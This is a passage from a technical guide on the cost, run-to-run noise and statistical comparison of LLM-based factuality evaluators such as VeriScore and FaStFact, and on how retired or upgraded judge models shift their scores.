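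The small judge was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it has probably learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes too. An audit needs human labels to find these mistakes, because comparing the small judge only with GPT-4o can't reveal errors they share.

SAFE, by contrast, adds cost by making extra model calls to rewrite each claim and check its relevance. Song and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the fixed wording of those two prompts alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims with GPT-4. At that rate, 13,524 claims would cost about $230 before any searching or judging.

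### Extraction and judging in one call

VeriFastScore saves time by giving one model the whole response and all the search results together. It searches for each sentence rather than each claim, because it has no list of claims yet. An average response takes 14 searches, compared with 23 for VeriScore.

| Per response | VeriScore | VeriFastScore |
|---|---|---|
| Search cost | $0.01725 | $0.0105 |
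| Time spent searching | 21.4 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Time spent on model calls | 83.0 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

Rajendhran and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 6.6 times, but the average times in the table give only 4.5 times. They might have averaged the speed-ups for individual responses instead of dividing the average times. At 4.5 times, scoring 490 such responses one after another would take about 3 hours instead of 14, but would save only $3 on search.

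VeriFastScore only approximates VeriScore. Their scores had a correlation of 0.80 across individual responses and 0.94 across the average scores of 12 subject models. Random errors in single responses partly cancel in an average, so VeriFastScore is better suited to ranking models than to judging whether a single answer is accurate.

Some of the loss probably comes from searching by sentence instead of by claim. When VeriFastScore received evidence from searches by claim, the correlation was 0.87, although that test also included a second set of prompts. For about 40% of claims, the searches by sentence returned none of the pages that the searches by claim had found.

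One of the researchers also checked by hand 401 claims that VeriFastScore had extracted from 21 responses. VeriFastScore mislabeled 8.5% of them, and in about three quarters of those errors it accepted a claim it should have rejected. It missed claims in 29% of the responses. In half of these, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, which could seriously distort the score of a long text.

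Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a model to predict the score directly, without listing any claims. Its accuracy was 75% on the training data but only 45% on the test data, and they abandoned the idea.

### Fewer searches, or better-aimed ones

A judge can often classify a claim correctly without a search. FaStFact, another recent evaluator, lowers q by searching only for claims that the model can't settle from its own knowledge. Wang and colleagues compared it with other evaluators on 380 long responses, using GPT-4o-mini throughout.

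The table applies the budget's prices to their token and search counts. Coverage is the share of human-labelled sentences that received a verdict from the evaluator, and balanced accuracy is calculated only on the sentences with a verdict. Both are averages that also include two sets of scientific answers.

| Evaluator | Searches per response | Cost of 100 responses, cheap model | Cost of 100 responses, expensive model | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
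|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | $9.60 | $71.00 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | $3.40 | $23.80 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| ElementCheck | 21.3 | $2.30 | $19.90 | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| FaStFact | 4.7 | $0.90 | $14.00 | 44.1% | 59.1% |

(FaStFact's searches fetch full web pages through a different service, so its actual cost may be higher.)

FaStFact is the cheapest, but it gave no verdict on more than half of the sentences. On 2,468 sentences that it, VeriScore and ElementCheck all covered, its balanced accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 74.4% for VeriScore. With cheap search, skipping every search would save at most $10 on the 490 biographies, which is too little to justify that loss of accuracy. Skipping makes more sense when the search service is expensive. The user can then search for a random sample of the skipped claims to estimate how often the judge was confidently wrong.

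SAFE had the highest cost and the lowest balanced accuracy, but the comparison may be unfair to it. Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if any claim from it failed. SAFE extracted 94 claims per response and VeriScore extracted 34, so each sentence had more chances to be counted as unsupported under SAFE. They also developed ElementCheck, so the comparison with that method needs an independent test.

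In iterative search, the judge reads the first results and then either gives a verdict or issues another search query, so the program runs extra searches only for claims that need them. The evaluator FIRE works this way. ElementCheck does something similar for complicated sentences. It checks the links between the people, places and things in the sentence, writes a narrower claim about any link it can't settle, and searches again.

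Wang and colleagues tested the value of the second search with GPT-4o-mini.

| Evidence for the first check | Balanced accuracy, one round | Balanced accuracy, with a second search for unresolved parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten search results | 55.3% | 70.5% |
| Twenty search results | 53.9% | 67.0% |
| Passages from five full pages | 51.1% | 65.6% |

A second, more targeted search helped far more than retrieving more results from the first. Restricting the detailed check to complicated sentences reduced the share that needed another round from 58.6% to 21.4%, with no loss of balanced accuracy.

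Paying for full pages did not help in this test, and Song and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. They opened the full pages behind the search results for 15 claims that annotators could not settle, and could confirm only one. They also found that the first search result helped to settle a claim 35.6% of the time, the sixth to ninth between 27% and 29%, and the tenth 13.3%. Dropping the tenth result would therefore save some tokens and lose little useful evidence, but keeping only five would discard results nearly as useful as the first.

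The second search also changes the score. With it, GPT-4o-mini accepted 48% of unsupported sentences, down from 84%. For a text in which 80% of the sentences are truly supported, the measured score would fall from about 92% to 81%. Anyone who adds iterative search to save money on other evidence should treat the resulting setup as a new evaluator configuration.

### Budgets and the scores people publish

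A fixed collection reduces s to almost nothing, apart from the computing needed to store and search the passages. Huang and Chen cite "resource and budget constraint" as their reason for switching from Google to Wikipedia. They estimate that each evaluation run cost $25 in model calls even with free search.

Search costs add up when factuality labels are used for training. FactAlign trains a model on such labels in three rounds, each using answers to 1,140 new prompts. With 40 claims per answer and two searches per claim, one round would need about 91,000 searches, or $68 at Serper's 2025 rate. A research group that repeats the training to test each part of its method pays for the searches again each time.

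The budget probably affected their choice of judge as well. Huang and Chen used GPT-4 to grade helpfulness and GPT-4 Turbo to write prompts, but gave the claims to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Grading helpfulness takes one call per answer, while scoring factuality takes at least one per claim. This difference keeps cheap judges in use long after better ones appear, so a recent paper may not have used a recent judge. In 2026, Wang and colleagues had access to GPT-5.1 but still ran their cost comparison on GPT-4o-mini, and SAFE was too expensive for them to test on any other model.

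### More prompts, a better judge or human labels

More prompts reduce random error, and in the budget above each additional biography costs only about 3 cents with the cheap judge and 16 cents with the expensive one. The next section explains how many a comparison needs. However, if a judge makes different mistakes on different subject models, it distorts the measured gap between them, and adding prompts only makes the estimate of that distorted gap more precise.

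A better judge can reduce that distortion and make real gaps easier to see. As shown in the section on judges, a judge multiplies the gap between two subject models by s − f, where s is the share of true claims it accepts (not the price of a search) and f is the share of false claims it accepts. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a new judge that multiplies s − f by g and leaves the random error unchanged helps as much as using g² times as many prompts.

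In Wang and colleagues' results, ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini accepted 87% of the supported sentences and 44% of the others, so s − f was 0.43. With GPT-5.1, it accepted 67% and 20%, so s − f was 0.47. That improvement is equivalent to using about 21% more prompts. In the 490-biography budget, the extra prompts would cost $3, while the expensive judge would add $62. The expensive judge would have to multiply s − f by about 2.3 to be the better purchase on these grounds alone.

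A more expensive model isn't always a more accurate evaluator. When VeriScore ran on the newer, more expensive GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini, its balanced accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points on all five groups of general-purpose texts but rose on both sets of scientific answers. The model extracted the claims as well as judging them, and the two runs didn't cover the same sentences, so differences in judging may not fully explain these changes.

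Human-labelled claims are the best first purchase for anyone who doesn't yet know the judge's error rates. At the prices Min and colleagues paid, two people could each label 300 claims for a total of $60 to $90. The labels would also show whether the errors come from the extractor, the evidence or the judge. Min and colleagues found that most of the ChatGPT judge's errors involved missing evidence, and in that case the money is better spent on search. Running the expensive judge on the same 300 claims would cost another $1.44 and show whether it is worth the additional $62.

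## Repeating the run to measure noise

Two runs of the same evaluator on the same subject model rarely give the same score. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, and the two F1@100 scores differed by 1.51 points (95% confidence interval −2.05 to +5.04). The interval includes zero, as expected when a model is compared with itself, but it also includes differences large enough to publish as improvements.

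### Where the variation comes from

At least five things can move a score when nobody has changed the evaluator on purpose.

| Source | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Another set of prompts might be easier or harder | More prompts, paired comparison |
| Subject model's sampling | The model writes a different answer to the same prompt | More prompts, more answers per prompt |
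| Extraction | The same text yields a different list of claims | More prompts, repeated extraction |
| Live search | The same query returns different results | Stored results for reruns |
| Judging | The same claim and passages get a different label | More prompts, repeated judging |

Rerunning the same prompts can't measure the noise that comes from the choice of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if both models always give the same answers, the gap means little, because another 100 questions of the same kind could easily move either score by 5. The spread of scores across prompts shows how large this noise is. A report that runs a benchmark five times and gives only the variation between runs leaves it out.

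When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, fewer than half of the responses got the same list of extracted claims both times. This is a strict test because a single reworded claim makes the whole list count as different. Even if each claim had a 97% chance of reappearing unchanged, a biography with 28 claims would get an identical list only 43% of the time. The lists therefore change often, but this doesn't mean the scores change much.

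Search results vary too, as the overlap of 0.86 between identical Google searches showed. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Search Agents Should Ask* that a hosted search service can return different snippets, rankings and websites on different days, because web pages change and the provider can update its ranking without notice. They recommend running all the models in a comparison within a short period and saving the raw results.

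In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models decide whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, a task similar to judging claims against fixed evidence. Each model labelled the same summaries three times with the same settings. The table reports self-agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

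| Judge | Self-agreement | Balanced accuracy, average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Only Qwen3 came close to 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Yet the standard deviation of balanced accuracy between runs was only 0.3 to 2.1 points, because many of the label changes cancelled each other out.

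Suppose a judge gives inconsistent verdicts on 20% of claims, accepting each of those half the time, so that two runs disagree on 10% of all labels. The factual precision of one 28-claim biography would typically differ by about 6 points between runs, but the average over 490 biographies would differ by only 0.3 points. As with VeriFastScore, the noise matters much more for checking a single text than for ranking models.

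### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how randomly the program chooses among them. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that, in theory, the same input should then always produce the same output.

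In practice the probabilities shift slightly between runs. Processors add long series of rounded numbers, and the rounding error depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with the batch size, which is the number of requests the provider processes together. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that users of a hosted model control neither. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several processors and at several batch sizes, and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

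When the run is repeated, a judge that answers with one word can change its verdict only on close calls. An extractor that writes hundreds of tokens, or a judge that reasons before it answers, has many more chances to produce different output.

Estimates of this noise vary widely. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points across hardware and software setups. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, but that its overall success rate at writing test cases stayed close to 96% in three runs.

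Another drawback of running the subject model at temperature zero is that it can change the score as well as the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a true-or-false test where a model's chance of answering correctly varies by question and is spread evenly between one third and one. The model's average score is 67% with normal sampling but 75% at temperature zero, because it then always gives its more likely answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. The subject model should run at the temperature its users will have.

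*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) notes that saving and reusing every model reply makes a run repeatable. But the saved run is only one of many that could have happened, so getting the same score from the cache doesn't show how much scores vary between fresh runs.

### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Amatya and colleagues first estimated FactAlign's gain over its original model without pairing, and got +2.72 points of F1@100. The repeat run on 64 prompts had shown that noise alone could produce a difference that large. They then scored both models together on 190 prompts, in one judge session and with the retriever in the same state, and compared the results prompt by prompt. This gave nearly the same gain, the +2.68 reported in the section on evidence sources, but with an interval entirely above zero (+1.28 to +4.15).

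The interval is narrower partly because there were more prompts. Going from 64 to 190 prompts would by itself shrink the half-width from 3.5 points to about 2.1, but the actual half-width was 1.4. Pairing probably explains much of the remaining difference, although the two intervals come from different comparisons.

A small invented example shows why pairing helps.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | B − A |
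|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| 2 | 62 | 63 | +1 |
| 3 | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| 4 | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| 5 | 18 | 24 | +6 |
| Average | 47 | 50 | +3 |

Both models do well on prompt 4 and badly on prompt 5, perhaps because one person is famous and the other obscure. An unpaired analysis treats that spread as uncertainty about the gap and gives a standard error of 14.8 points. The differences in the last column vary much less, and their standard error is 1.3. In general,

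SE(B − A)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

where SE is the standard error of an average score and r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. Real correlations are usually lower than in this example. At r = 0.5, with equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example says it falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his own formula gives 1/12. His estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference uses the 1/9 and should be about 727.)

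Pairing the two models' scores by prompt removes the effect of prompt difficulty that both models share. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove extraction noise, because the extractor processes each model's text separately.

### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap estimates the interval by imitating the choice of a new set of prompts:

1. For each of the N prompts, subtract model A's score from model B's.
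2. Draw N prompts at random from the list, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the prompts drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Amatya and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

In the example, one draw might be prompts 2, 5, 5, 1 and 4. Their differences are +1, +6, +6, +4 and −1, which average +3.2. Five prompts are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the procedure is the same for 500. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. Testing several models against one baseline raises the chance of a false positive, so Amatya and colleagues also apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

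Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many prompts, where the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for pooled precision, which divides all supported claims by all claims. Step 3 then adds up the counts for the prompts drawn and recalculates each model's ratio.

### Why claims from one text are not independent

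Claims from the same biography tend to fail together, so a user with 490 biographies and 13,524 claims can't calculate the margin of error as if the claims were independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong, and if the person is obscure, the search may find nothing for any of the claims. Claims that partly duplicate each other also pass or fail together.

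When texts have similar numbers of claims, a standard approximation gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information:

effective claims = all claims / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of claims per text and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two claims from the same text. With m = 27.6 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 13,524 claims give as much information as about 2,140 independent claims. For a pooled precision of 43%, the margin of error is then 2.1 points, compared with 0.8 points if all 13,524 claims were independent. Miller found a similar gap on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

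Resampling whole prompts in the bootstrap, with all their claims, accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. Larger groups, such as several answers to one prompt or several prompts about one person, should also stay together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several wordings and resamples whole questions because the wordings are not independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons.

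### How many prompts a comparison needs

The half-width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. If a pilot with N prompts has a half-width of h, reaching a half-width of t takes about

N × (h/t)²

prompts. The 64-prompt repeat run had a half-width of about 3.5 points, so a half-width of 1 point needs 64 × 3.545², or roughly 800 prompts. The paired comparison on 190 prompts had a half-width of 1.435, and starting from that gives a lower figure.

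| Target half-width | Prompts needed, from the 64-prompt run | Prompts needed, from the 190-prompt paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 200 | 100 |
| 1 point | 800 | 390 |
| 0.5 points | 3,200 | 1,570 |

These figures apply to F1@100 on one kind of prompt, so other users should start from their own pilot. Scoring 800 texts from each of two subject models would cost about $45, based on the previous section's price of about 3 cents per biography with a cheap judge.

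If the interval's half-width is 1 point, the comparison will miss a true gain of 1 point about half the time, because the measured gain will fall below 1 and the interval will include zero. Detecting that gain 80% of the time takes about twice as many prompts, or 800 even with the smaller spread of the paired comparison.

The arithmetic also assumes that the variation is independent from prompt to prompt. A search service that performs badly for an afternoon affects hundreds of prompts at once, and adding more prompts that afternoon won't average out the error. Repeating the run doesn't remove judge bias either. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, Messing shows that ordinary 95% intervals captured the right value less often as the number of comparisons grew. This happened because the intervals became narrower while leaving out the uncertainty from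 the choice of judge and judging prompt.

### New prompts or repeated runs

If V is the variance between prompts, W is the variance between runs on the same prompt, and the user averages K complete runs on each of N prompts, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K)/N

Repeated runs reduce only the second term. In an example from Miller where W is twice V, running every prompt twice cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts costs about as much as running every prompt twice, but it halves the variance. New prompts are therefore the better use of the budget as long as suitable ones are available. Messing's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, support this. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions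 first and on different wordings after those ran out.

Repeated runs are worthwhile when the set of prompts is fixed. Wang found that, in paired comparisons, a model's answers to the same question usually varied more than results varied between questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, he estimates that the smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points without pairing to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 when the user also averages repeated answers. His data come only from tests with right and wrong answers. Repeated runs may help less with factuality scores, because each score already averages over the dozens of claims in a text.

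Averaging the scores from repeated runs is better than taking a majority vote on each claim, unless the user intends to change the evaluator. If a judge accepts a claim 60% of the time, the majority of three runs accepts it 65% of the time, so voting shifts the score as well as reducing its noise. Majority voting improved accuracy for all three judges that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, which is a good reason to use it, but only if it is applied to every text in a comparison.

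### Isolating each source

To find out which part of the evaluator causes the noise, the user saves the texts, claims, search results and labels from one complete run, then repeats progressively less of it:

1. **Keep only the prompts.** The subject model writes new answers, and the evaluator scores them from the beginning.
2. **Fix the texts.** The extractor processes the saved texts again, followed by new searches and new judging.
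3. **Fix the claims as well.** The program searches again for the saved claims, and the judge labels them.
4. **Fix the evidence as well.** The judge labels the saved claims again using the saved search results.

For each step, the user takes the difference between each text's new score and its original score, squares the differences and averages them. Both runs vary, so this average is twice the variance of one run, and the user divides it by two. The user then subtracts each step's variance from that of the step before to separate the sources of noise. The figures below are invented.

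| Fixed | Typical difference per text (points) | Variance of one run | Share due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 14.1 | 100 | Subject model's sampling: 60 |
| Texts | 8.9 | 40 | Extraction: 25 |
| Texts and claims | 5.5 | 15 | Search: 10 |
| Texts, claims and evidence | 3.2 | 5 | Judging: 5 |

With these figures, a perfectly consistent judge would lower the variance only from 100 to 95, so paying for repeated judging would gain little. The same calculation can include the choice of prompts. Suppose a second subject model is equally noisy, and the paired differences between the two models have a variance of 250 across prompts. Noise within prompts accounts for 200 (100 from each model), and real differences between prompts account for the other 50. Averaging several answers per prompt would then help a great deal.

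At the previous section's prices with a cheap judge, the four repeats would cost about $9 for 100 biographies, plus the cost of the new answers. With 100 texts, each variance estimate is accurate only to within about 30%, so a small share of the variance may come out as zero or negative. Caching of model replies and search results must be off for the parts that are rerun, or the noise will appear to be zero. The interval between runs matters especially for step 3. Repeating the searches within an hour is enough to measure the noise in a comparison that takes an afternoon, but if the comparison takes two weeks, the searches need to be repeated two weeks apart.

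## Replacing a retired or updated model or search service

Repeated runs within a week show how much an unchanged evaluator's scores vary. Tracking factuality scores for longer is harder because companies also retire the models that evaluators run on and change the search services that supply the evidence.

### Retirement dates

Most of the evaluators described so far used OpenAI models, and several of those models are no longer available. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, access to text-davinci-003, FActScore's original extractor, ended on 4 January 2024. OpenAI named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement, and Wanner and colleagues used it to compare extraction prompts. The replacement's own shutdown date came less than three years after text-davinci-003's.

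The table combines that notice with OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which covers most of 2026, and with OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns as of November 2026.

| Model | Example of its use | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | FActScore's extractor | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | VeriScore's prompted extractor | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Wanner and colleagues' extractor | 28 September 2026 |
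| GPT-3.5 Turbo, versions 1106 and 0125 | Judges such as Huang and Chen's | 28 September and 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | Saeed and Razniewski's judge | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | VeriScore's prompted judge | 23 October 2026 or 14 January 2027, depending on the version |
| GPT-4o mini | MedScore's extractor | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | One of ElementCheck's two models | 1 April 2027 |

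VeriScore's extractor was a pinned model version, which kept OpenAI from replacing it silently, but OpenAI still shut it down 26 months after the date in its name. Newer models may be available for less time. GPT-5, dated August 2025, is scheduled to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini only three months ahead, and its shutdown list gives no reason. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". It is safer to plan for three months' notice than for six.

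A recommended replacement can itself be retired soon after the original model. OpenAI suggested replacing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini, but gpt-5-mini shuts down about ten weeks after gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

An evaluator can also depend on saved prompts and fine-tuned models hosted by OpenAI. Prompts saved on the company's servers as reusable objects stop working on 30 November 2026, so the prompt text should be kept in the evaluator's own code. A fine-tuned model is shut down with its base model, so a custom judge built on GPT-4o mini will also stop working in January 2027.

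The lists themselves need checking. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the same forum, one developer pointed out that gpt-4-1106-preview was listed with a shutdown date in October 2026, although OpenAI had already shut it down in March. An evaluator can look up a model's shutdown date through OpenAI's interface at the start of every run.

### Retirement, silent change and loss of access

An announced retirement is the easiest of these problems to handle, because the user can run the old and new models side by side while both are available. Sometimes another host extends that period. Microsoft let existing Azure customers use text-davinci-003 until 14 June 2024, five months after OpenAI's own cut-off, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

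In a silent change, the provider alters a model or service but keeps its name. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) cites work by Pozzobon and colleagues, who found that updates to a commercial service for rating the toxicity of text changed researchers' earlier results, and even the ranking of the models they were comparing. A dated model name reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since the provider still controls the hardware and software that run the model.

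Access can also end while the model still exists. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested twelve language models as essay graders on Amazon's hosting service. Partway through, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model, and the service began refusing requests for it. The study therefore has that model's grades for the Portuguese essays but not for the English ones.

Sunkavalli noticed because the study included a recurring check for silent changes, in which every model graded the same twelve essays at the start, at a fixed point in the middle and at the end. A user of a factuality evaluator can do the same with a few dozen saved claims and their passages. The user first runs them several times to see how many labels normally change, then investigates any later run in which many more do.

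Using an openly available model reduces the risk of losing access to it, but only for someone who has kept a copy. FActScore's second judge ran on the original LLaMA, and Lage and Ostermann report that its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are no longer easy to obtain.

### FActScore rebuilt with open models

Lage and Ostermann rebuilt the evaluator with Olmo as extractor and Gemma as judge, and their results show how a complete replacement can change scores. The table compares their scores for ten subject models with the two sets that Min and colleagues had published, both of which used InstructGPT as extractor. The Inst-LLaMA column includes the word check.

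The last column shows how far each open score is from a straight line fitted to the first and third columns. The next subsection explains the fit.

| Subject model | ChatGPT judge | Inst-LLaMA judge | Open models | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 | −1.7 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 | −0.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 | +0.6 |
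| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 | −1.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 | +3.3 |
| MPT Chat 7B | 30.1 | 27.9 | 20.7 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 25.1 | 20.8 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.7 | 17.1 | 13.5 | −0.5 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 | −1.7 |

The open configuration's scores are 8 to 25 points lower than the ChatGPT judge's. A reader who mixed the two sets of scores would conclude that GPT-4 writes less accurate biographies than InstructGPT.

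Lage and Ostermann emphasise that the open scores correlate with both older sets at above 0.99 and that the ranking stays the same. The correlations are right, but the ranking does change in the second column, where ChatGPT is ahead of GPT-4, although the half-point difference is too small to mean much.

The gaps between subject models change from column to column, which is a more serious problem. Alpaca 13B leads Vicuna 7B by 8.8 points in the first column, 3.4 in the second and 1.0 in the third. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT is 1.5, −0.5 and 3.6 points. The correlation can still be 0.99 because the ten models range from very weak to strong, and any reasonable evaluator can tell StableLM from GPT-4. People who publish comparisons usually care about much smaller differences.

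Lage and Ostermann changed the extractor, the judge and the prompts together, so we can't tell from the table which change lowered the scores. The judge was probably not the main cause. In an earlier test on human-annotated biographies by InstructGPT, the score from Gemma was about a point higher than the score from the ChatGPT judge, but InstructGPT's score in the table falls by 16.9 points. This is only weak evidence that the new extractor and its prompt were responsible, because the earlier test used different biographies and apparently gave Gemma the annotators' corrected claims.

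### Converting old scores to the new scale

It is tempting to treat the two sets of scores like Fahrenheit and Celsius and convert one into the other. The formula from the section on judges shows when this would work. If an old judge accepts a share s₁ of true claims and f₁ of false ones, and a new judge accepts s₂ and f₂ of the same claims, their scores m₁ and m₂ for a text are related by

m₂ = f₂ + g × (m₁ − f₁), where g = (s₂ − f₂)/(s₁ − f₁)

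This is a straight line, and subject models fall exactly on it if each judge's error rates are the same for all of them. In practice those rates vary from model to model, and the extractor's behaviour may too, which scatters the models around the line.

For the table above, the least-squares line from the ChatGPT judge's scores to the open ones is

open score = 0.688 × old score − 1.01

The line's prediction is furthest off for Vicuna 7B. It predicts 25.7, but the model scored 29.1 under the open configuration. Converting 29.1 back to the old scale would give 43.7 instead of 38.9, an error of nearly 5 points.

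The misses also show how accurate a conversion is likely to be for a model outside the table. Suppose a report gives another subject model a score of 62 with the ChatGPT judge, and nobody kept the model's biographies. The line converts this score to 41.6. Because the line is fitted to only ten data points, the 95% prediction interval is about 4 points either way, so the open configuration might have given a score from 37 to 46. If a newer model scores 44 under the open configuration, the user can't tell which of the two models is better.

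A conversion also applies only to the pair of configurations it was fitted on. A line fitted to the Inst-LLaMA judge's scores instead is 0.85 × old score − 2.4. An old score of 60 therefore becomes 40 or 49, depending on which of FActScore's two judges produced it, and publications don't always name the judge.

Such a line is reasonable for a rough conversion of an average score when all of the following hold:

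- The original texts are lost, so nobody can score them again.
- The old and new configurations are exactly the ones used to fit the line.
- The texts are of the same kind, here biographies, and the old score lies within the fitted range, here 17 to 73.
- The difference that interests the user is much larger than the prediction interval.

The line is not useful for ranking close competitors or correcting the score of a single biography. It also doesn't apply to F1@K, because it was fitted to precision.

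If the texts still exist, it is better to score them again. At the prices assumed in the section on cost, scoring 490 biographies with a cheap judge costs about $14 and avoids an error of several points. Lage and Ostermann could make their comparison only because Min and colleagues had released the biographies.

### What happened when other judges were upgraded

Four studies from 2026 tested what happens when a newer or larger model replaces a judge model. They cover essays, research proposals, search results and preferences between answers, not claims checked against evidence. They show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to predict how far a factuality score would move.

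ElementCheck's acceptance rates, given in the section on cost, better indicate how much a model change can shift a factuality score. For a text in which 60% of the sentences are truly supported, they imply that changing from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1 would lower the score from about 70% to 48%. GPT-5.1 is larger as well as newer, so an ordinary update might change the score less.

Newer judge models aren't consistently stricter than older ones. Sunkavalli had judge models grade 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models.

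| Change of judge | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale. If a school changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its grades would fall sharply even if the students wrote equally well. Checking the correlation with human grades would do little to reveal such a shift. All twelve judges in the study had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average grades for the same essays differed by up to 219 points.

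**An average score can hide a faulty judge model.** Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, asked old and new versions of three open models to rate machine-learning research proposals. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Rerunning the same version also changes the top group, and the new version added only about 14 percentage points to that change.

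Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which was the clearer sign of trouble. It still wrote sensible comments specific to each proposal, and it could tell good proposals from bad ones when asked only to list defects. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't occur on a set of code reviews. The failure depended on the combination of model, prompt and task, so a user could not have predicted it from the model's general reputation for quality.

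**The effect of changing model versions depends on the prompt.** Yu and colleagues had successive versions of several model families grade how relevant a passage was to a search query. On the same dataset, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. They found no consistent improvement from newer versions.

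They also counted cases in which the older model was right and the newer one was wrong. With the first prompt, this happened on 28% of query–passage pairs across two datasets. (These cases make up nearly half of the older model's correct grades. The paper describes them as 28% of those grades, but agreement fell by too much for that to be true.) Smaller updates produced fewer such cases, and the figure was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

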